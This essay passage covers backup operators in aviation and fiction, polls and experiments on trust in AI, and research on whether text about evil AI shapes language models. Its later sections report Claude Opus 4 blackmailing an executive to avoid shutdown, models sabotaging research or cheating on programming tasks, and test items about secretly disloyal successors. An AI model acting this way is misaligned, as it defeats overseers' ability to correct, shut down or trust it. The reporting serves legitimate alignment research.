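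The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), citing industry needs and progress with unmanned aircraft, had researchers study whether the arrangement could be as safe as having two pilots awake. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that this "can currently not be demonstrated".

This does not show that the idea is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the new cockpit systems meant to make up for the missing pilot, so nobody could say how well they would work. According to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025), the agency needs more research and new technology before it can recommend single-pilot flying on large airliners. Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025) reports that the agency had already put off its decision on reduced crews from 2027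 to 2030.

The sleeping pilot is about as pure a backup as exists outside fiction, and Rutten and colleagues found three main difficulties:

- People are groggy when they wake up, a state called *sleep inertia*, which can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The sleeper would have to wake, understand the problem and put on a mask in that time.
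- A pilot who falls ill at the controls needs someone to notice. In an older simulation, the other pilot took 90 seconds on average. The researchers found no instrument that could match a colleague, who can see someone sweating or ask a question.
- Two pilots check each other's decisions. Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. One pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot had come back.

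For the second problem, Rutten and colleagues consider a device that prompts the pilot to respond from time to time, much as HAL's hibernation timer does. They warn that it could raise false alarms as well as miss real ones. A false alarm matters more if the machine then takes command. In the airline proposal, the aircraft would only wake the other pilot and keep flying steadily until that pilot took over.

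### Waking up to an engine fire

In a second experiment, reported in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) tested the sleeping pilot directly. They put five two-pilot crews into an Airbus A320 simulator in Germany. The pilots arrived at three in the morning. From half past six, the captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the cockpit with electrodes on his face to record his sleep.

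For three of the crews, the destination airport closed unexpectedly after 67 minutes and the captain had to wake his colleague. Three minutes later an engine caught fire. The other two crews completed the full two-and-a-half-hour rest, and the fire broke out 40 minutes after it ended, when the sleeper should have recovered. Nobody had told the pilots that the rest might end early.

The crews with a newly woken pilot dealt with the fire as quickly as the others. This is very thin evidence in the stories' favour. The researchers had wanted twenty pilots but couldn't recruit that many. One of the three woken first officers also decided that he wasn't fit to act, so his captain did everything himself, with more effort. With one case in three, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate of such decisions runs from about 1 to 91 per cent.

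The woken pilots also had the advantage of already being in the cockpit, and an engine fire has a set procedure that pilots practise. A strange fault with no procedure would have been harder. Even so, crews said that working as a team again after the interruption was difficult, partly because the woken pilot had missed so much. They had no special procedure for the handover briefing, and having one might have helped.

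Boredom was more evident, with the captains reporting more boredom and fatigue while flying alone than before or afterwards. In four of the five crews, someone reported high fatigue, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. The early start must have contributed, but a 150-minute rest period is also five times Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet display. An airline using this system could end up with neither pilot fully awake.

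The pilots in the A350 simulator also had trouble with the rule that someone who has just woken should stay out of decisions for a fixed time. Several called it artificial, especially when the person waking up was the captain. They may well be right that no captain would sit quietly through an emergency, but people tend to think they have recovered from grogginess before they have.

### Watching AI agents

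A growing number of office workers supervise AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's paper to this work, because the agents usually do the job while a person monitors them and may step in if something goes wrong. The post is commentary by someone in the software business, and its argument depends on how well the analogy with industrial plants holds.

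Some of Bainbridge's argument holds very well for agents. She worried that the first people to monitor automated plants were former manual operators, who relied on skills that later generations wouldn't have. Many people who check an agent's work today also learned to do that work themselves. Their successors may not, and a company wouldn't notice the difference while the agents were doing well. Checking is also hard for the reason she gave, since an agent can produce work faster than anyone can read it. She suggested that a computer supervised by a person might have to make decisions using methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if this is less efficient, though few companies that bought agents to save time will like that.

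The analogy is weakest on urgency. A crew has to respond to an engine fire at once, but a contract or a piece of code can usually wait, so a reviewer who has lost track can stop the agent and spend an afternoon catching up. Bainbridge ends by noting that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have time. The danger is greater when an agent's actions take effect immediately, or when there is so much to review that people approve it unread.

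Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without an AI gaining it. This applies to supervisors, who may lose the ability to do or judge the work even though the agent has done only what they asked. Of the seven works, only *WALL-E* tells this story at any length. The *Axiom*'s passengers lost their abilities by relying on chairs and screens, which had no goal of taking control.

### What the stories get right

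The stories portray boredom accurately. Bowman and Poole fill their days with tests, chess and exercise, and McCrea asks for a status report just to hear "unchanged" over and over. Pilots alone in a simulator also got bored within a couple of hours.

The stories are probably right about status as well, though the evidence is thinner. Bainbridge thought skill was a large part of a worker's standing, both at work and outside it. She knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She also noticed that workers whose jobs had shrunk to monitoring insisted on high pay, as the last sign of the status they had lost. Kirk shows a similar concern for status when he walks off the bridge after the "Captain Dunsel" remark, and so does McCrea when he guards his morning announcements. But the plant is a single anecdote, and the European simulator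 studies measured fatigue and workload rather than pride.

Loss of skill gets much less attention. In "Reason", "The Ultimate Computer" and "The Inquest", the machine hasn't been in charge long enough for anyone to lose any skill. The silo officers in *WarGames* leave the story. Bowman forgets where a part is, but he studies for two hours a day and stays capable. Lost skill is central only in *WALL-E*, where McCrea's ancestors lost their skills over centuries and he recovers them in a day or so.

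Most of the stories therefore put an obstacle between a competent person and the controls, such as a force field or a locked door. This is much easier to film than someone missing a problem on a panel that looks normal. Once the hero gets past the obstacle, the problem is more or less over. Real backups usually have no such obstacle. The Soyuz 15 cosmonauts could have taken over but didn't see in time that they needed to.

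The stories also make it look easy to catch up. Sunday wakes after thousands of years and is soon winning arguments on the bridge. Real crews wanted a proper briefing after a first officer had slept through part of an Atlantic flight. Sunday would still have missed far more than that, even if hibernation in the 23rd century doesn't leave anyone groggy.

Lem's story comes closest to the research on what happens in an emergency. Pirx is an experienced commander and has been awake the whole time, but when the emergency comes he doesn't know what to say. This fits Bainbridge's view that people are much less effective under time pressure.

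## What people say about machines in command

These stories draw on intuitions that their writers expected audiences to share. Spock's objection to serving under a computer appeals to the idea that machines should not make the final decisions, and Kirk's humiliation as "Captain Dunsel" appeals to the idea that people should not become unnecessary. In "Reason", Powell relies on the intuition that a machine that does the job better has earned its authority, which can conflict with both of these ideas.

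Most of the recent polls on these questions are American, so their results may not apply in other countries. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern about AI is lower in many of 24 other countries.

### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) studied New York Times coverage because pollsters had only recently begun asking about AI. They searched more than 3 million articles from 1986 to 2016 and found some 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three online workers labelled each paragraph for its mood and for particular hopes and fears. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control rose to more than three times its 1980s level, although optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to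 one over the period.

The rise is based on only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, and a mention counted even if only one worker labeled it that way. Fast and Horvitz did find a similar rise in Reddit posts between 2010 and 2015. But newspapers report the worries of journalists and their sources, which may differ from those of readers.

Summaries of articles from 1956 to 1986 link robots mainly with missiles in the 1950s and with space in the 1960s and 1970s. So American newspaper readers in 1968 had mostly read about robots in connection with space, where Kubrick and the *Star Trek* writers set their stories.

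Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) asked a British sample about four hopes and four fears for AI. The fears included an AI uprising and human obsolescence. They paired obsolescence with the hope of an easier life, a pairing that roughly describes the plot of *WALL-E*. Only the ideas of an easier life and a longer life made people more excited than concerned.

Americans have become more concerned about AI since then. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults, in which 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. In 2021 the figures were 37 and 18 per cent.

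### Who should have the last word

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About 8 in 10 American adults called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Few people would call human control unimportant when the question mentions no drawback. But support was just as high in a September poll that did mention one, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In that poll, 86 per cent favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

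Surveys are more informative when they ask about particular decisions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July and August 2026 survey of 5,154 adults about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than 1 in 10 would let AI make the final decision on any of these without human supervision, and between 45 and 54 per cent wanted it to play no part. In hiring, 34 per cent would let it assist without deciding, compared with 26 per cent in parole. The respondents were not a random sample, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between support for assisting and support for deciding is too wide for sampling alone to explain.

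Spock's objection has a fairly close equivalent in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March. Eighty per cent said they would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules, while 15 per cent said they would be willing. The question didn't specify how good a supervisor the program would be, so some people may have refused because they expected it to be bad at the job. Spock, by contrast, objected just after M-5 had won its first drill.

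### If the machine is better

In the March poll, people also said what they would want if AI were proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Three per cent would want to rely on AI alone, 14 per cent on a human alone, and 81 per cent on both. Powell left Cutie in charge because it held the beam better, so he would presumably agree with the 3 per cent.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, takes the answers as a sign of distrust. That fits the 14 per cent, who chose the less accurate reader. But many of the 81 per cent who wanted both may accept that performance should decide, and think two readers will perform better than one. Suppose the AI misses 5 tumours in 100 and the doctor misses 10, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will miss only 1 tumour in 200. The benefit disappears if the doctor stops looking closely because the AI is usually right, which Bainbridge's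 work on operators suggests is a real danger.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who think AI drives a car worse than people do fell by seven points, and the share who think it gives worse medical advice fell by five. But their overall opinion of AI has barely improved, with 39 per cent thinking it does more harm than good, compared with 40 per cent in 2023. The changes in how they rate its abilities are small, though, and they still rate AI below people on every task that Gallup asked about in both years, so few of them have yet had to decide what a machine deserves if it performs better than people.

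### Other people's jobs

Pew found that 71 per cent of adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Gallup asked about the next 10 years and got 79 per cent. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70 per cent expected fewer job opportunities, up from 56 per cent a year earlier. The questions had different time spans and answer options, which may explain some of the gap between 70 and 79 per cent, but the share is rising in all three polls.

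These are forecasts, and someone could expect fewer jobs and welcome it. The AP-NORC poll comes closer to measuring what people value. In that poll, Americans were about as likely to want the government to prioritise protecting workers as to want it to keep AI under human control.

People worry much less about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 30 per cent of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21 per cent in April 2025, and 69 per cent were not. Most American workers still seem to think a machine will replace "the other guy", as McCoy put it to Kirk, rather than them.

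Many also think the job losses are deliberate. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78 per cent said AI companies and developers were trying to encourage the use of AI to replace human workers. The same share said the companies wanted more power for themselves. But 68 per cent said the companies were trying to make people's tasks easier, so plenty of respondents must have seen both aims.

None of these questions separates losing an income from no longer being needed. The passengers on the *Axiom* are comfortable and have nothing to do. Asking people in a poll whether they would accept that life would reveal more about the fear of not being needed than a forecast about jobs does.

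### After the machine makes a mistake

Experiments can show what people choose when money depends on it. The best-known series is by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first of their five studies, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school and predicted how well real students had done, using the students' application data. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. The experiment ran as follows:

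1. One group made 15 predictions and saw how accurate they were. Another group saw the model's results, a third saw both, and a fourth skipped this stage.
2. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for 10 more students.
3. Each prediction close enough to the student's real result earned a dollar.

The model beat the human forecasters in all five studies. According to the researchers' later account, most people chose it if they knew nothing about its performance. People who had watched it make predictions, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than they did. The same thing happened in a study where the alternative was a stranger's predictions, so vanity can't be the whole explanation.

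One possible reason, according to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), is that people expect too much of an algorithm at first and then doubt that it can learn from its mistakes. HAL's makers encouraged such high expectations by advertising a perfect record.

Yet Bowman and Poole have better reason than the participants to react strongly to one mistake. No model can predict exactly how a student will do, so a few misses are weak evidence that it is no longer the better forecaster. HAL has supposedly never made a mistake, so a single one suggests that something has broken. HAL also controls the crew's air, so keeping a faulty HAL could kill them, whereas the participants risked only a dollar.

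### A small override is enough

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tried giving people some control over a model's predictions. They asked 288 people to predict 20 high school students' results on a maths test, and told them that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some participants had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all. Others could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and another group could overrule 10 of the 20.

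People who could adjust the model's predictions were considerably more likely to use it, and they predicted better as a result. In a second study, how much they could adjust the predictions made little difference. In a third, people who could make adjustments were more satisfied with the process and more likely to think the model predicted better than they did.

Vostok's designers had counted on a similar effect when they gave cosmonauts manual controls, mainly to reassure them. The experiments suggest that this can work, but also that people pay little attention to how much control they have. A limit of 10 percentiles stops someone from ruining a good prediction, but also from fully correcting one that is off by 30. That tradeoff is acceptable for test scores, but on a spacecraft, an override just large enough to make the crew accept the computer may be too small to protect them when it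 is wrong.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Other researchers have found the opposite preference. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises eight experiments by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, in which people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This held for estimates about an image (202 people), the popularity of songs (215) and romantic matches (286), where researchers had expected people to reject the algorithm.

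These results conflict less with Dietvorst's than they seem to, because his participants also tended to choose the model until they saw it make mistakes. In an experiment with 403 people, the preference for algorithms also weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites earlier research that found experts in a field are often more averse to algorithms than other people are. Kirk is an expert comparing a computer's judgement with his own, so he is in the position where people are most likely to resist, regardless of how good the computer is.

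People may also override algorithms to protect their reputations. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) presents a mathematical model of workers whose decision to follow or override an algorithm gives their employer a clue to how skilled they are. Less skilled workers would do best to follow it, but they sometimes override it to look more capable. The model shows that this can be rational, but only data could show how common it is. If Weitzner is right, some captains would overrule a good computer to avoid looking like a dunsel.

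### What the combined studies find

A team that includes Jackson Lu of MIT combined 163 studies, with over 82,000 reactions to AI in 93 kinds of decision. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), the team found that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a person and feel that the task doesn't require attention to anyone's individual circumstances. People tend to favour AI for detecting fraud but resist it in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

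This makes Powell's decision look more ordinary than the poll on medical scans does. Aiming an energy beam is a very impersonal job, and he has just seen Cutie do it better than he could. The finding also fits the Rutgers results, since parole and college admission both call for a judgement about one person. But a group of coders rated each kind of decision, according to MIT Sloan, so the results show more about which tasks people will hand to AI than about why one person agrees and another refuses.

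Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 people, mostly to learn how consumers respond to AI. On average, people responded less favourably to AI than to the alternative, but the difference was small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to the alternative would be more favourable than one to AI about 56 per cent of the time. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and had almost disappeared in the most recent years.

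Lu's team found that people liked AI more when it had a physical body, but Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to AI with a body. So it's unclear from these two analyses whether a crew would rather take orders from a robot like Cutie or from a voice like HAL's.

Aversion has faded in experiments while concern has grown in polls. This may be because the experiments mostly test attitudes to AI doing a limited task, whereas the polls cover what it will do to society or whether it should have the final say. People can like a tool and still worry about what it will lead to. In the Rutgers survey, 72 per cent of adults had used a major AI tool, and 48 per cent of those who used AI every day said they were worried about it.

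### Flying without a pilot

In 2017 the Swiss bank UBS asked about 8,000 people in several countries whether they would fly in an aircraft with no pilot. Fifty-four per cent said they were unlikely to, and 17 per cent said they were likely to. The survey is old, and it measured people's expectations about a service that nobody was selling. Passengers might change their minds after ten years of safe flights, or if fares were lower.

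Zehnle and colleagues later found more negative responses in transport than in business and management. Keeping an aircraft level requires no knowledge of the passengers as individuals, so Lu's team's reasoning implies that people should accept an automatic pilot once they think it is better than a human pilot. They may be reluctant because they don't think so yet. It may also matter that passengers can't take over or get off, unlike someone who can adjust a prediction by 10 percentiles. The UBS question doesn't show which reason matters more.

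### How wording changes the answer

Some of these opinions are unsteady. In an October 2025 survey of 1,770 American adults by Yahoo and the polling company YouGov, 61 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, according to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025). But 63 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it. The two figures add up to 124 per cent, so at least 24 per cent of the sample must have called both outcomes likely.

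A few of them may have been thinking of a machine like the Chimp, which is in control despite being stupid, though "so intellectually advanced" hardly describes it. More probably, people call anything they can imagine happening "somewhat likely" and tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. A headline based on only one of the two questions would be misleading.

How much people appear to fear a machine uprising also depends on what other choices a poll question gives them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing so on their own. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults that month that didn't force a choice, most people worried that AI would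 act on its own to harm people, and a larger majority worried about what people would do with it.

In Quinnipiac's March poll, 51 per cent opposed letting the military use AI to select targets and 36 per cent supported it, but people were almost evenly divided on using AI for military surveillance. The difference suggests that people's views depend on the stakes as well as on who is using the AI. The question about targets didn't say whether an officer would approve each one, so we can't tell how many opponents would accept AI if a person did.

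Most of the seven stories also have people behind the machine, such as Starfleet, the planners of *Discovery*'s mission or the head of Buy N Large. Americans seem about as suspicious of the real equivalents. Most want people to keep control of AI, but they don't trust the companies and government likeliest to have it. In the September poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a February Pew survey of 5,119 adults, in which 59 per cent distrusted companies to manage AI responsibly and 67 per cent distrusted the government to regulate it.

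## What the stories change: experiments on audiences and on language models

Polls can measure how many people want to keep machines under human control, but not whether films like *2001* made them want it. A frightening film might make its viewers distrust computers, but people who already distrust computers might be more likely to see it. Writers might also be drawing on a worry that was already common, as the *Star Trek* writers did with automation.

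Some surveys have found that frequent viewers of science fiction are keener on AI than average, but they may have liked technology before they saw a film about it, so these comparisons don't show whether the films changed their views. To test this, researchers can pick half of a group at random to watch a film about a rogue computer, show the other half a different film, and ask everyone the same questions. Because chance decided who saw which film, a clear difference in the answers is almost certainly due to the films. Asking again a few weeks later would show whether the difference lasts.

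### "Killer robots"

Campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person making the decision, call them "killer robots". The Estonian think tank ICDS (2018) quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who wondered whether people would fear such weapons if science fiction had not "primed us with visions of killer robots".

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans for a 2018 paper, which they summarise in Good Authority. They asked people for their views on autonomous weapons and which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. A randomly chosen half answered the film questions first, so they had fictional robots in mind when they reached the questions about weapons. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed the answers.

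Neither the name nor the reminder made a significant difference across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the most avid viewers were even more opposed if they had answered the film questions first.

The link between viewing and opposition is only a correlation. The effect of the reminder on avid viewers is better evidence, because people were randomly assigned to get the reminder, but it comes from a small group. If a tenth of the sample were avid viewers, for example, each half would have had about 50 of them, and the margin of error on the difference between those two groups would be around 20 percentage points.

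Young and Carpenter also didn't show anyone a film. They tested whether mentioning killer robots changes the minds of people who have known about them for decades. To answer Scharre's question, they would have needed Americans who had never come across such a story, and there can't be many.

In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that people supported a campaign to ban the weapons just as much when she called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". She concluded that campaigners were channelling a fear the public already had. When people explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. That supports her conclusion a little, although people often don't know where their opinions came from.

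### What else a story can shift

Fiction does change some political attitudes in experiments, though not always the expected ones. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but there was no sign that it lowered their trust in politics. Stories about a computer that seizes a ship might similarly make people more willing to approve of Bowman disconnecting HAL without changing their trust in computers, an effect that a poll about trust alone would miss.

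A few words can also affect support for AI. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment within a national online survey. People who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box, the container in Greek myth that released the world's evils. We can't tell from this difference which message changed people's minds. Opinions about AI in general may be easier to change than opinions about machines that kill, which would explain why the wording mattered here and not in Young and Carpenter's survey.

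The consultancy Engagious included references to science fiction and Hollywood in a script about AI risk and found that they gave listeners a familiar reference point (*AI message testing August 2026*, 2026). After hearing about present problems and future risks, conservatives grudgingly accepted some government regulation. The film references may have helped them follow the argument, but the problems described in the script could have persuaded them without those references.

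A story can also affect policy without moving public opinion if it reaches someone with power, as *WarGames* reached Reagan. It might also reach the people who design machines. Jordan, Mubin and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature*, searched 5,812 papers from a leading conference on how people use computers. Only 83 contained the words "science fiction" or a variant, and 31 of those did so trivially, for instance in a list of film genres. One of the others, on conflict between people and robots or software agents, adapted its title from HAL's refusal to let Bowman back into the ship. The search would have missed papers that named a film without calling it science fiction. A mention also doesn't prove that fiction influenced the research, since a researcher may pick the title after doing the work.

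### Is a story evidence?

A film may change people's minds without giving them a good reason to change. Critics call it *generalising from fictional evidence* when someone cites HAL to show what real computers will do. HAL kills the crew because Kubrick and Clarke decided that it would. No real event required them to write it that way, so the film provides no example of how real computers behave.

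Stories can also make an outcome seem more likely than it is, because details make a plot more convincing even though each one is another thing that has to happen. In *2001*, the planners must hide an order, the secret must upset HAL, the crew must decide to disconnect it, HAL must find out, and it must choose to kill them. If each step had an even chance once the previous one had happened, the whole sequence would happen about 3 per cent of the time. Disaster could also come about in other ways, and someone who has learned from HAL to watch for a murderous computer may overlook a less dramatic danger, such as a supervisor who has stopped reading what an AI agent produces.

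Policy Forum, however, argues that people who mention *Frankenstein* in debates about biotechnology are using it to express concerns that come from science's real failures. In the 1990s, scientists and politicians who supported research on human embryos brought up *Frankenstein* and *Brave New World* more often than their opponents did, to reassure the public that they weren't doing what those stories describe. Policy Forum even claims that research on near-Earth asteroids grew out of novels and films.

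Both sides seem right. *2001* doesn't help us estimate how often a computer will turn on its crew, but it does suggest things to check. Designers of a real spacecraft can ask whether the crew know every instruction their computer has been given, and who can cancel one, without believing that a computer is likely to act like HAL.

### Language models as readers

Language models learn from these stories during *pretraining*, in which a developer has a model repeatedly predict the next word in an enormous collection of text and adjusts the model to improve its predictions. The collection includes a great deal of fiction and other writing about AI, so the model learns how computers in such texts usually behave.

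Developers then train the model further to act as a helpful assistant. Some researchers worry that an assistant in a position like HAL's will act as computers do in such stories. They call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* gives a harmless example of how it might work. Researchers trained a model on text that included the lines "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

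Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies the idea, told Transformer that the mechanism is probably real but that the problem is still "pretty hypothetical". He notes that real models misbehave in ways that closely match what people had predicted online. The predictions may have caused the behaviour, the people who made them may have been right, or researchers may be finding only what they look for. A science fiction writer who commented on the article thinks the predictions were right. In his view, fictional and real AIs both resist being switched off because staying on helps with almost any goal.

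With language models, researchers can run the comparison that Scharre's question requires, because they can train a model on text that hardly mentions killer robots.

### A model that has hardly heard of HAL

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is very small by current standards. One version learned from ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI along with sinister non-human characters, including HAL 9000. The filtering affected about 9 per cent of the text. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in one version's text and well in the other's.

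The researchers then gave each version 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action.

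| Training text | Situations like those in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would score 50 per cent. On the first set, the ordinary model scored only slightly higher, and the model with added bad examples scored about 50 per cent. An average near 50 per cent could result from strong leanings in both directions, but it is weak evidence that the model had learned to be a villain. The bad examples also made no difference in situations they didn't cover, while the good examples had a much larger effect that carried over to new situations.

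The study does not isolate the effect of science fiction. The filter removed news, research and everyday discussion of AI as well as fictional AI villains. The added documents mixed research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plots, and any of these could have produced most of the effect.

An appendix does test fiction alone, using two sets of training text. One consisted of 5,219 out-of-copyright stories with a kindly AI written in, so that Huckleberry Finn has a happy and steadfast AI companion. The other had 28,872 new stories about a virtuous being that the model would later be told to play. Both worked far less well than the mixed documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that too much of each story goes to scenery and other characters, and that a small model may not be able to apply kindness in a quiet tale to a crisis. The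 mixed documents were also much more like the test questions. All of these stories were about good AIs, and nobody tested the effect of giving a model only extra stories about HAL.

Further training all four versions to act as assistants reduced the differences between them. When the researchers then instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time and the version with good examples 9 per cent. The gap was 25 points, down from 36.

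More surprisingly, the model with added bad examples now behaved better than the ordinary one, which shouldn't happen if bad stories simply make bad models. Tice and colleagues think that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. The result may also be partly due to chance, since they could afford to train each version only once. All these figures come from short two-choice questions, so they show which answer a model picks, not how it would act if it were running a ship.

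### Anthropic's blackmail test

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has blamed such text for its models' misconduct in tests. In 2025 it gave each model control of an invented company's email. The messages revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in up to 96 per cent of runs. The set-up is close to that of HAL, who learns of the plan to disconnect him by reading the astronauts' lips.

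In a statement on X in May 2026, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* quotes, Anthropic said it believed the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil". Anthropic's technical account names fiction more directly. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, propose that Claude took the test for the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. They think it most likely learned those expectations from science fiction. They offer two main pieces of evidence:

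- In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had attached good behaviour to the Claude character, and that the model fell back on older expectations when it played someone else. But it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name.
- Extra training on stories about admirable AIs improved the model's behaviour, although the stories weren't about blackmail. A large set of such stories, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

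The name test fits the theory, but it would fit equally well if the older expectations came from news or research papers instead of science fiction. Transformer reports that during training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from published research transcripts.

The training result shows that good stories help, but not that bad stories caused the blackmail, since a remedy can work without addressing the original cause. Training on material quite different from fiction also worked. When Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which it advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, the misconduct almost disappeared.

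Futurism's *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* accuses the company of blaming humanity's writing for a fault in its own product. That is a fair response to Anthropic's statement on X, but the company is more self-critical in its technical account. There it says that Claude 4's safety training was mostly ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using software tools to act on its own, so older expectations could still shape the model's behavior in that setting.

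According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the shorter public version, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. Haiku 4.5 had trained on very similar scenarios, so its score is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Sonnet 4.5 had also trained on them and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic also concedes that its checks can't rule out other harmful actions.

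### OpenAI's wider test

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* had tested how far this kind of training carries over. Researchers made three versions of a model about the size of the company's o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and the third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and programming, but left out safety training, which could have hidden the effect of the documents.

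On Tice and colleagues' questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the version with good examples and the version with bad examples mostly scored about the same. In tests where the model acted on its own, such as programming tasks it could pass only by cheating, the three versions did not differ significantly on average.

One of the conversation tests was a version of Anthropic's blackmail scenario. The model trained on good examples behaved better than the one trained on bad examples, as Anthropic would expect. But the model trained on bad examples still did at least as well as the one trained on neither, which counts against the claim that text about evil AI causes blackmail. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make the subject more prominent to the model. They might also make it better at detecting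 tests, in which case the good scores would be less reassuring.

OpenAI calls these results preliminary. It tried only one collection of documents, added late in training, and says it may not have used enough of them. Anthropic's stories also described why their characters acted as they did and how they felt about it, which may have made the stories more effective as training data. So the two companies' results don't necessarily conflict.

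None of the three teams ran the test that would settle whether fiction itself affects a model. That test would train two models on the same text, including news and research, but remove the stories about rogue computers from one model's text. At the scale Tice and colleagues used, training each model would take about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, and a convincing result would need several models of each kind.
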